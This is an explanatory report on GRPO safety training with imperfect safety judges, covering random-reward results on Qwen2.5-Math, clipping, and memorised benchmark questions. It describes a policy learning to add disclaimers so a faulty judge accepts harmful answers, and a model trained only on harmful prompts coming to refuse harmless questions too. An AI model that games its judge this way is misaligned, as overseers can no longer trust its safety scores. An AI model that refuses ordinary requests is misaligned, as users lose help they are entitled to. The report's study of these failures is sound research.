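# Does GRPO learn from its safety judge? Noisy rewards, random rewards and what safety gains show

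## GRPO, safety judges and three ways a safety score can rise

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for training large language models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, and later used it for the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Developers of open models now apply it to mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, and to safety, where the reward usually comes from another model.

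A safety judge is a model that reads a response and scores whether it is safe. Judges make mistakes. A model that behaves more safely after GRPO training on a judge's scores may have learned from the judge, but the gain alone does not establish this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, includes an experiment in which random rewards raised one model's mathematics score by 21.4 points.

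Two measures of safety recur in this work. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. Researchers track it because a model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero.

### One training step

A GRPO step starts from a batch of prompts. The training program freezes a copy of the policy, which is the model under training, and samples a group of $G$ answers to each prompt from that copy. Each sampled answer is a rollout. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 and *DeepSeek-R1* groups of 16; safety studies often use 8. Every rollout $o_i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and GRPO converts the rewards of the group into advantages:

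$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

GRPO makes an answer more probable if it scores above its group's mean, which gives it a positive advantage, and less probable if it scores below. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network of similar size to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group mean instead, which saves memory.

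The program then changes the weights $\theta$ so as to increase this objective:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{G}\Big(\frac{S_1}{|o_1|}+\dots+\frac{S_G}{|o_G|}\Big)\Big]$$

$$S_i=\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)$$

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})},\qquad D_{i,t}=u_{i,t}-1-\log u_{i,t}$$

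$\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts $q$ and the groups of answers sampled for them, and $S_i$ sums the contributions of the tokens in answer $i$, which are the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. Answer $i$ has $|o_i|$ tokens; $o_{i,t}$ is its $t$-th token, and $o_{i,<t}$ is everything before that token. $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of a token under the current weights, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ under the frozen copy that produced the answers, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ under a reference model, usually the policy before reinforcement learning. The ratio $u_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current weights. The constant $\varepsilon$ sets the width of the clipping range, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty $D_{i,t}$.

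Clipping limits how far one batch of answers can move a token's probability. If $\varepsilon=0.2$ and a token has probability 0.50 in an answer with a positive advantage, the objective stops growing once the probability reaches 0.60, where the ratio $\rho$ is 1.2. If the advantage is negative, the objective stops growing once the probability falls to 0.40. Because the limit applies to the ratio, a token that starts at 0.01 can reach only 0.012, while one that starts at 0.90 can't reach its upper limit, which would be 1.08.

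The effect of clipping depends on the training settings. At the first update on each batch, the current weights match the frozen copy, so every ratio equals 1 and nothing is clipped. With only one update per batch, the clipped objective therefore reduces to the unclipped one, as the *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's training library notes. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch. *DeepSeek-R1* split each large batch into 16 parts and updated on each in turn, so clipping could take effect, but it set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in its first reinforcement learning stage. At that value, the lower limit has no effect, and the upper limit applies only after a probability has grown elevenfold. *DeepSeek-R1* also defines the ratio over whole answers, while *DeepSeekMath* defines it for each token.

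The penalty $D_{i,t}$ estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is zero when the two models give a token the same probability and positive otherwise. *DeepSeekMath* gave the penalty a weight $\beta$ of 0.04, and *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001. *DeepSeek-R1* also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which lets the policy move far from its starting point in stages. Hugging Face sets $\beta$ to zero by default, so many open training runs do little or nothing to keep the policy near its starting point.

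*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies the division by $|o_i|$ as a source of length bias. This bears on safety because each token of a 20-token refusal carries twenty times the weight of each token in a 400-token answer with the same advantage. The paper also objects to dividing by the standard deviation, since this gives different questions different weights. Some later versions of GRPO drop one or both divisions.

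### A judge in place of an answer key

Safety has no answer key, so open safety training uses a judge to score answers. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model this way. A moderation service rated each answer to a harmful prompt from 0 to 1 on several kinds of harm, such as hate and violence. The answer received the full reward of 1 if its worst rating was below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus its worst rating. A separate model scored answers to harmless prompts for helpfulness. In early runs without harmless prompts, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the answers got shorter and the model defaulted to refusing, even when the question was harmless.

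A judge can make two kinds of error. It makes a false accept when it scores a harmful response as safe, so the response earns reward, and a false reject when it scores a harmless response as harmful, so the response earns none.

Papers use conflicting names for these errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies checkers of mathematical answers and treats acceptance as the positive outcome, so a wrong answer that passes is a false positive. Papers on guard models, which are classifiers that screen for harmful text, treat the detection of harm as the positive outcome. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) computes the false negative rate from unsafe examples that a judge classifies as safe. The benchmark *TRACE* (2026) follows the same convention, so the 9.58 per cent false negative rate it reports for the guard model PolyGuard-8B on prompts refers to harmful prompts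 that the model classified as safe. A "false negative" in a guard-model paper is therefore a false accept in this report.

Neither error is rare. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked safety judges against 6,442 human-verified samples from adversarial testing and found that the judges were, on average, only slightly better than chance. A judge can also make one kind of error more than the other. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), Lee, Moon and colleagues tested a commercial judge whose confident errors were all false accepts.

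### Eight answers worked by hand

Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to a harmful request, four safe and four unsafe, and the judge gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to the rest. If every verdict is right, the rewards have a mean and a standard deviation of 0.5. Each safe answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each unsafe answer has an advantage of −1.

If the judge accepts one unsafe answer, five answers have a reward of 1 and three have 0, so the mean is 5/8 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) ≈ 0.484. Each accepted answer then has an advantage of 0.375/0.484 ≈ +0.77, and each rejected one has −0.625/0.484 ≈ −1.29. The last row of the table shows the opposite mistake.

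| Judge's verdicts | Accepted / rejected | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 4 / 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| One unsafe answer accepted | 5 / 3 | 0.625 | 0.484 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| One safe answer rejected | 3 / 5 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that when rewards take only two values, the positive advantage equals √(n⁻/n⁺), where n⁻ and n⁺ are the numbers of rejected and accepted answers in the group. With three rejected and five accepted, the formula does give √(3/5) ≈ 0.77. These figures use the population standard deviation, as does *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026). Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven rather than eight, gives +0.72 and −1.21.

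The wrongly accepted answer's advantage has gone from −1 to +0.77, the same as that of the four safe answers. GRPO applies this advantage to every token in the answer, so the harmful instructions become more probable, along with any polite sentence that introduced them. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including what it accepts by mistake.

Safe answers still receive a higher advantage on average, +0.77 against −0.77 for unsafe ones. That gap is 1.55, where a perfect judge would produce 2. Before the division by the standard deviation, the gap in average reward is 0.75 instead of 1. This 0.75 is J, which is one minus the false-accept rate minus the false-reject rate.

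Many judges return a probability instead of a verdict, and dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify small differences between these scores. Suppose seven answers score 0.99 and one scores 0.97. Their advantages are +0.38 and −2.65, the same as for seven rewards of 1 and one of 0 (some programs add a small constant to the denominator, which reduces the effect slightly). Once a policy refuses almost every harmful request, differences of a hundredth in the judge's score can therefore produce full-sized updates, whether or not those differences mean anything. As Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, the advantages all vanish only when the rewards in a group are identical.

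The effect of false accepts over thousands of groups depends on whether they follow a pattern. The chance of a random error depends only on the true label. For example, the judge might accept one in four harmful answers, whatever they contain. The chance of a patterned error also depends on some feature of the prompt or response, such as the topic or the opening words. Egashira and colleagues, who call patterned errors systematic, note that the rates of random error stay constant during training, while the rates of patterned error can change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid them.

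If a judge accepts harmful answers that begin with a safety disclaimer, every group that contains such an answer reinforces the disclaimer and the harm together, and the policy soon produces more of both. Random errors do not reinforce any particular style of harmful answer. Errors that depend only on the prompt have a different effect, because the policy cannot choose its prompts. If the judge passes everything on one topic, all eight answers to a prompt on that topic earn the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from them.

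### Drift, elicitation and judge-specific learning

Researchers have to establish that a safety gain is real before asking where it came from. *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns that a model can look robust merely because its response style leads the judge to miss harm. Chen and colleagues checked for this by measuring the average error of Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, with three evaluators. Average error combines harmful answers and over-refusal. Ordinary GRPO lowered it by 4.1 points when measured with the guard model Llama-Guard-3, 4.0 with GPT-6 and 3.0 with human annotators, so on this model the improvement was modest and did not depend on the evaluator.

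A real gain can come from drift, a change in behaviour that training causes even when the reward carries no information. If a coin flip decides each reward, every answer has an expected advantage of zero. But each update still makes the answers that happened to be rewarded more likely, and the updated policy generates the next group, so the effects of chance can accumulate. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) simulated uninformative rewards for a policy with only two possible answers and no clipping. The policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over the answers, grew only when the policy began with a strong enough preference for one of them. A model that complies with nearly every harmful request has such a preference. Training on random rewards might therefore increase its refusals, though a two-answer simulation is weak evidence about a full language model.

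Elicitation, by contrast, increases the frequency of a behaviour that the model could already produce. If a model sometimes refuses harmful requests before training, any reward that favours refusing can make it refuse routinely. That reward could come from a judge or from a program that searches for "I can't help with that". Even a reward for short answers might be enough, because refusals are short.

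*DeepSeekMath* contains early evidence that GRPO works largely in this way in mathematics. After training, the majority answer among several samples was right more often, but the chance that at least one sample was right did not improve. The paper concluded that training had apparently promoted correct answers the model could already produce, without improving its underlying ability. *AlphaAlign* (2025) applies the same idea to safety, using a simple checkable reward intended to bring out a model's existing awareness of harm, although it trains with PPO instead of GRPO.

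When Kim and colleagues trained on harmful prompts alone, the model ended up refusing whatever it was asked, which looks like elicitation in its crudest form. A reward can block that shortcut by also penalising over-refusal. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) uses GPT-4o as a judge that rewards refusing harmful requests and penalises refusing harmless ones. A policy trained on that reward has to distinguish the two kinds of request, but it may have been able to do so before training, so elicitation remains a possible explanation.

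Judge-specific learning is a change in the model that depends on what this particular judge accepts and rejects, and that a cruder reward would not produce. It can be desirable. For example, *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to grade whether the reasoning assesses the risk of a request, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether they agree, and whether the answer offers useful advice. The grader is given guidelines written for each prompt. A reward based on a phrase search could not teach a model which advice suits which request. Learning to add a disclaimer that makes a faulty judge accept harmful answers would also be judge-specific, but undesirable.

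These sources can operate together in one run, and the judge still matters when training elicits behaviour the model already had. In the group of eight, the policy produced all four safe answers before any update, but the judge's verdicts determined that those answers, rather than the other four, became more probable. Sun and colleagues' method also combines these sources by design. Before GRPO starts, they fine-tune the model on examples that assess a request, identify and justify the danger, refuse, and redirect the user. When the grader later rewards that sequence, it reinforces what the model has just learned from the examples.

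Changing the reward and comparing the results helps distinguish the sources. Suppose a model's attack success rate starts at 40 per cent and falls to 37 per cent under coin-flip rewards, 15 per cent under a phrase search for refusals and 10 per cent under a judge. Drift could plausibly explain about 3 points of the fall. A further 22 would require a reward that favours refusing, and the last 5 would be the difference between the judge and the phrase search. This subtraction is rough because the effects may interact rather than add up. Even if the judge and the phrase search produced the same rate, the model could still have learned something specific to the judge, because two models with the same attack success rate can fail on different requests, each on those that its own grader let pass.

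## Random rewards that raised Qwen2.5-Math's test scores

The 21.4-point gain in Gupta and Joshi's survey comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a group based mainly at the University of Washington. The group trained open language models on mathematics with GRPO and replaced the usual reward for correct answers with progressively worse ones, down to a coin flip. They posted the paper in June 2025, revised it in February 2026 and presented it at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

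### Six rewards for one model

The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had tuned for mathematics. It was trained for 300 steps on problems from DeepScaleR, a public problem set. For each batch, the program took 64 problems, sampled 16 answers to each, and divided the 1,024 answers into eight parts, with one weight update per part. The clipping constant $\varepsilon$ was 0.2, and the KL penalty had a weight of zero.

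Every reward was either 0 or 1. The table gives the gains on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems on which the model scored 49.4 per cent before training.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain in points | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | The correct answer | 29.1 | 78.5% |
| Majority vote | The model's own most common answer in 64 samples taken before training | 27.1 | 76.5% |
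| One example | The correct answer, with a single problem as the whole training set | 26.0 | 75.4% |
| Incorrect labels | A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 73.5% |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 | 70.8% |
| Format | Any final answer inside a LaTeX box, right or wrong | 13.8 | 63.2% |

For the incorrect-label arm, the researchers kept only the problems on which the majority vote was wrong, and rewarded the model for giving that wrong answer. They suggest this could help for two reasons. Many of the wrong labels were close to the correct answer, so the model was still rewarded for largely sound reasoning. The model also had to produce a readable final answer to get any reward, which makes this partly a format reward.

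The abstracts of the 2026 revision and the ICML paper both repeat Shao and colleagues' figures of 21.4 points for random rewards and 29.1 for true labels. Nathan Lambert, one of the paper's co-authors, gave different figures in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* (2025). He reported gains of 15.8 points for random rewards, 19.8 for format, 21.2 for incorrect labels and 24.6 for true labels. Part of the difference may come from when training stopped. In the June paper, the random-reward model rose from 65.0 per cent at step 150 to 70.8 at step 300, while the format-reward model fell from 71.4 to 63.2, so the order of the two weakest arms depends on the stopping point.

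The pattern held on AIME 2024, a much harder competition, where true labels added 15.3 points and the random, incorrect and format rewards each added about 10. It mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models in the study. There, rewards other than true labels changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. The test has only 30 questions, so differences below about two points may be noise. Shao and colleagues speculate that the newer questions are less similar to what Qwen learned in pretraining. Later researchers asked whether Qwen had memorised the older questions.

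The starting score of 49.4 per cent is also somewhat doubtful. It comes from Qwen's default prompt, and the model is very sensitive to prompts. When the researchers put a paragraph of "lorem ipsum" placeholder text before each question, accuracy rose to 68.8 per cent without any training. That gain of 19.4 points is only two points smaller than the gain from 300 steps of random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in several reinforcement learning papers with official and standardised evaluations, and listed this paper among those with discrepancies. *Spurious Rewards*, a short review by the chip company Graphcore's research team, gives the two conflicting baselines as 49.4 and 64.3 per cent. Measured from 64.3, the gain from random rewards would be 6.5 points.

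### The same rewards on Llama and OLMo

The researchers repeated the experiment on eight more models, with the same data and settings. Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which started at 36.8 per cent on MATH-500, improved only when the reward carried information about the answer. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, started at 9.0 per cent and improved only with true labels. Under spurious rewards, the changes in these two models' scores ranged from a loss of 11.5 points to a gain of 0.4.

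Incorrect labels and format rewards clearly helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, which lack the extra mathematical tuning, but random rewards did not reliably help them. The gains from random rewards therefore occurred mainly in the two Qwen2.5-Math models. The 1.5-billion-parameter version improved later, after 100 steps, and gained only 4.9 points on AMC, another competition test.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, barely improved under any reward, including one based on true labels. Shao and colleagues think the models' earlier training had produced the available gains.

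### Python that nobody runs

To explain the difference between models, the researchers read their answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes a Python program in the middle of a solution, then predicts the program's output, since it has no interpreter to run it. The paper calls this code reasoning. Asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model wrote a short script, gave the output as 10.816653826391969, which is correct to the last digit, and then derived the exact answer, 3√13.

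Before training, 65.0 per cent of the model's answers on MATH-500 contained code. Those answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for answers in words alone. (A table in the June paper gives 35.0 instead of 28.0, but only 28.0 is consistent with the overall score of 49.4.) With most of the rewards, roughly 90 per cent of answers contained code after about 15 training steps. With random rewards, the share rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6 per cent. With true labels, code became more common at first, then declined as the model got better at solving problems in words. The researchers take that decline as a sign that the model was learning something from accurate rewards.

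The model's habit of writing code probably came from pretraining. When the researchers changed the numbers in a familiar question, the model wrote much the same program. But when they rephrased a question about converting 999 to base six as a story about counting objects, it stopped using code.

The switch to code explains much of the gain by either of two estimates, but other improvements must have contributed. If the accuracy of each style had stayed the same while code rose to 95.6 per cent of answers, overall accuracy would have been 0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 ≈ 59.5 per cent. That is a gain of about 10 points, a little under half of the 21.4-point gain. Shao and colleagues instead tracked each test question. Averaged over the rewards, 58.3 per cent of the net gain came from questions on which the model switched from words to code, and 21.4 per cent from questions it answered in words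 both times.

Random rewards may have raised the scores by reducing repetition. Qwen2.5-Math models tend to get stuck repeating themselves, and answers with code often avoid this. Training with a reward of 1 for any answer in which no string appeared more than ten times also raised the scores of both Qwen2.5-Math models, but gave the other models little or no improvement.

### Prompting, rewarding and forbidding code

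Code could correlate with accuracy because the model uses it on easier questions. The researchers therefore changed the amount of code directly, first by forcing every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Answers with code before training | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Overall accuracy, then with the forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | 49.4% → 64.4% |
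| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | 36.2% → 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | 41.6% → 22.2% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% → 18.6% |
| OLMo2-7B | none | – | 9.0% | 9.0% → 7.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | none | – | 36.8% | 36.8% → 15.2% |

One sentence raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points and lowered the Llama model's by 21.6. OLMo2-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B, uses code in nearly every answer but does worse with it, so frequent use of code doesn't by itself mean that code helps a model.

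The second intervention gave a reward of 1 to any answer containing the string "python", regardless of the result. Within 20 steps, more than 99 per cent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained code. Both Qwen2.5-Math models improved at least as much as they had with the forced opening, while the other models improved little.

The third withheld the usual reward from any answer that contained "python". Under this rule the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is strong evidence that its earlier gain had come from using code. With incorrect labels, the model kept its full gain on MATH-500 but gained less on the harder tests. True labels still improved its scores. Format and incorrect-label rewards alone had lowered OLMo2-7B-SFT's scores, but with the rule added they raised them by 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively.

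The paper reports no such ban for random rewards. Combining the two would be hard to interpret anyway, because the reward is no longer random if code can never earn it and other answers sometimes can.

### From coin flips to a push in one direction

None of this explains why random rewards should increase the use of code. It is not enough that code is common in the rewarded answers, as the authors' slides for *Spurious Rewards* explain. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so an answer that gets a 0 receives a negative advantage. If most answers contain code, then most rewarded answers and most penalised answers do too, and the two effects cancel.

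The cancellation can be shown in two steps. With the mean subtracted, the advantages in a group always add up to zero. A coin flip also ignores what an answer contains, so every answer in the group has the same expected advantage. Sixteen equal numbers that add up to zero must each be zero:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[A_i]=0$$

Without clipping, a token's contribution to the update is its advantage times the gradient of its probability ratio $\rho$. Since the advantage is independent of the token, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

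$$\mathbb{E}[A\,\nabla_\theta\rho]=\mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\rho]=0$$

It is reasonable to assume independence here even after the first of the eight updates. Each answer is used in only one update, so the coin flips that have already changed the weights were for other answers. Individual updates can still cause drift, but the updates have no preferred direction on average.

Clipping breaks the cancellation, because it removes positive advantages from the update once $\rho$ exceeds $1+\varepsilon$ and negative ones once $\rho$ drops below $1-\varepsilon$. Write $\mu$ for the average positive part of the advantage, $\mu=P(A>0)\,\mathbb{E}[A\mid A>0]$. The negative part averages $-\mu$, since the two add up to zero. If eight of the 16 answers get a reward, for example, the advantages are +1 and −1, and $\mu$ is 0.5. Averaging over the coin flips then gives

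$$\text{expected update}=\begin{cases}+\mu\,\nabla_\theta\rho & \text{if }\rho<1-\varepsilon\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if }1-\varepsilon\le\rho\le 1+\varepsilon\\[2pt] -\mu\,\nabla_\theta\rho & \text{if }\rho>1+\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

When rewards are random and updates are clipped, only positive advantages still count for a token whose probability has fallen more than 20 per cent since the batch began, so its probability goes back up. If the probability has risen more than 20 per cent, only negative advantages count, and it goes back down.

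The limits affect rises and falls differently because a probability cannot exceed 1. Shao and colleagues give the example of a token with a starting probability of 0.85. Its upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which it can never reach, so the downward pull never applies. The upward pull still applies if the probability falls below 0.68. A token that starts at 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, and small changes in the weights can carry it past either one. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the downward pull never applies to tokens that start above about 0.83. Shao and colleagues argue that over many batches this moves probability towards what the model already prefers, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes writing code.

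The last step is the least certain, because the algebra establishes the direction of the pull on a single token but not that thousands of such pulls add up to more Python. The June paper presents that part as a conjecture. Some evidence supports it, since the average probability of the sampled tokens rose during training with clipping and stayed roughly level without it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* also found that clipping under spurious rewards makes a model's outputs more predictable, but that greater predictability alone does not raise scores.

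The clipping account also doesn't easily explain why very rare random rewards worked about as well as frequent ones. The researchers varied the chance of a reward and found that 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and even 0.001 all eventually produced gains of 15 to 20 points, while zero produced none. At 0.001, only about one group in 64 contains a rewarded answer, so a typical batch has a single group with non-zero advantages. Most of the eight updates then have no gradient of their own, and the ratios have far fewer chances to reach the clipping limits.

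### Training without clipping

Shao and colleagues tested their explanation by removing the effect of clipping in three ways. In the first, they deleted clipping from the objective but kept the eight updates per batch. In the other two, they avoided clipping by making only one update per batch, either processing all 1,024 answers together or sampling answers to only eight problems at a time.

Random rewards added about 21 points with clipping, and the model used code more often. No version without clipping reliably improved scores, even in runs of 650 steps. The researchers repeated the comparison with several random seeds, the starting values for the program's random choices. Accuracy was stable in the single-update runs but varied widely in the runs with clipping deleted, a few of which reached high accuracy by chance.

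The single-update runs made an eighth as many weight updates, so their flat scores could partly reflect less training. The runs with clipping deleted made the full number of updates, and some of them improved. These results support the view that clipping makes the gain reliable, but they don't show that the gain requires clipping. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found, compatibly, that methods with an unbiased gradient left Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance unchanged under random rewards. They blame heuristics such as clipping and normalisation for the unexpected changes elsewhere.

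### Would refusal behave like code reasoning?

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) argues that random rewards raise a model's score only if the model already has a frequent behaviour that goes with high scores on the test. Llama didn't use code in its answers, so training had none to amplify. OLMo2-7B-SFT often used code, but code made its answers worse. *Echo Chamber* (2025) reports a related problem in experiments without random rewards. Reinforcement learning on a one-billion-parameter model amplified solutions in ordinary language, although another format from its pretraining data was more accurate at the start.

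Refusal is closely tied to better scores when the test measures attack success rate, because refusing a harmful request nearly always counts as safe. The link between writing code and getting the mathematics right is much weaker. On a test of over-refusal, refusals count against the model. A random-reward run that made a model refuse more would therefore improve its attack success rate score but worsen its over-refusal score.

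Refusal rates depend on the model and the prompts. A chat model may refuse most plainly worded harmful requests but comply with most of the same requests when someone disguises them. If clipping favours whatever is already common, random rewards should increase refusals in the first case and compliance in the second. The simulation without clipping in *Exploration vs Exploitation* suggests the opposite for a highly compliant model, so a safety team would need to know its clipping settings before expecting either result.

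A model's overall refusal rate also doesn't show how much room there is to amplify refusal. Suppose a model refuses 65 per cent of harmful requests. If it refuses each request about two times in three, training can amplify refusal, much as Qwen2.5-Math switched from words to code on the same questions. If it always refuses requests on some topics and never on others, each group of responses to a request contains only refusals or only compliance, and the overall rate may hardly move.

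The "python" reward is probably a closer comparison for a safety judge than a coin flip, since a judge is rarely that uninformative. That reward checked for a string and ignored whether the answer was right, yet it raised the test score and made an already common behaviour appear in more than 99 per cent of answers in 20 steps. A judge that mostly responds to the wording of refusals could have the same effect on a model that already refuses fairly often. Interconnects similarly argues that a buggy checker still changes the policy, possibly towards a bias in the training code, such as a preference for certain answer lengths.

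The ICML lay summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using spurious rewards as a routine control and testing several model families. For safety training, the starting model matters as much as the reward. Random rewards produced the largest gains in a base model with a weak default prompt, and they barely changed the scores of Qwen models that had already had reinforcement learning. Safety researchers often start from chat models with similar earlier training. If random rewards fail to raise such a model's refusal rate, that might mean only that the rate had little room left to rise.

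## What later checks found: memorised questions, seeds, clipping and mislabelled data

Shao and colleagues attributed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 21.4-point gain under random rewards to a habit of writing code, which clipping made more frequent. Later studies tested almost every part of that account. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, repeated the experiment with the same setup. Random rewards and incorrect labels again raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, the original benchmark, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or got worse.

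### Questions the model had seen before

Wu and colleagues suspected contamination: that the web text Alibaba used to train Qwen included the test questions and their solutions. To check, they gave the model the first 60 per cent of each question and let it continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word in 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. It also gave the right final answer to 53.6 per cent of these incomplete questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for Llama.

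| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

*Share of questions that each model completed word for word from the first 60 per cent*

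This pattern fits the earlier results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B well. Random rewards had helped it on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, which it had partly memorised, and much less on AIME 2025, which it had not. The pattern fits the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B less well. That model could complete a fifth of MATH-500 and a third of AMC, but random rewards had not reliably improved it, so memorised questions alone were not enough to produce gains.

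Wu and colleagues also found that part of the gain came from a low starting point. Qwen's official chat template, the fixed text that marks a conversation's turns, sharply lowered the model's score before training. Training with random rewards mostly brought the model back to the score it could reach without the template.

Training may also teach a model to put its answer where the grading program reads it. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this effect in models trained on correct rewards. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, 82 per cent of the gain reported for four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models disappeared when one program read both models' answers the same way. On MATH-500, the effect was close to zero for programs that read only the LaTeX answer box, because the untrained models already boxed nearly all their answers. However, Lyu prompted Qwen2.5-Math to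 box its answers and Shao and colleagues did not, so format may have contributed more to their gains.

To remove memorised answers altogether, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with between one and 20 steps. One five-step problem was

$$45^2-\frac{94}{6}\Big/\Big(\frac{76}{4}\Big/\frac{19}{5}-35^3\Big)+81^2\approx 8586.0004$$

A model almost never gets every decimal of such an answer right, so an all-or-nothing reward would rarely pay out. The researchers used a graded one instead, where $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the true one and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant:

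$$r=1-0.5\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\min\Big(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\Big)$$

An answer of 8586.5 to the problem above is off by about half a unit, so it earns about 0.75.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, in separate experiments with five-step and ten-step problems. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, and the trained model's average reward passed the best that the untrained model achieved in 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and produced small gains on five-step problems that faded on ten-step ones. Inverted rewards, which gave higher scores to worse answers, quickly ruined performance.

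Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than general mathematical ability, explains the gains from spurious rewards. The arithmetic experiment only partly supports this, because its questions differed in more than familiarity. Writing code without running it is unlikely to help with a long calculation, since the model still has to work out every step. So a gain that came from code reasoning would probably disappear on this test too.

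They still attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, which favours tokens with high probability, such as those in a memorised answer. In ten-step arithmetic, a typical token had a probability of only about 0.5. They argue that such tokens usually stay between the clipping limits, where random rewards have no net effect.

### Memorised answers inside the network

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards. They were looking for a mechanism that would explain why the model, if it had stored the answers, did not give them before training.

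Yan and colleagues first measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. Over 150 steps of training Qwen on incorrect labels, the perplexity of MATH-500's correct answers fell, while the perplexity of the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. They interpret Qwen's result as a sign that the model formed a shortcut from question to stored answer and became worse at ordinary language modelling as a result.

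The researchers then copied internal activations between the two versions of the model, one layer at a time, to find where the shortcut starts. It appeared to start in layers 18 to 20. When they restored the original weights in the feed-forward parts of those layers, accuracy on supposedly memorised MATH-500 questions fell from 98 to 86 per cent. The model had scored 78 per cent before training, so the reset removed 12 of the 20 points gained. The same reset made no difference on LiveMathBench, the uncontaminated control.

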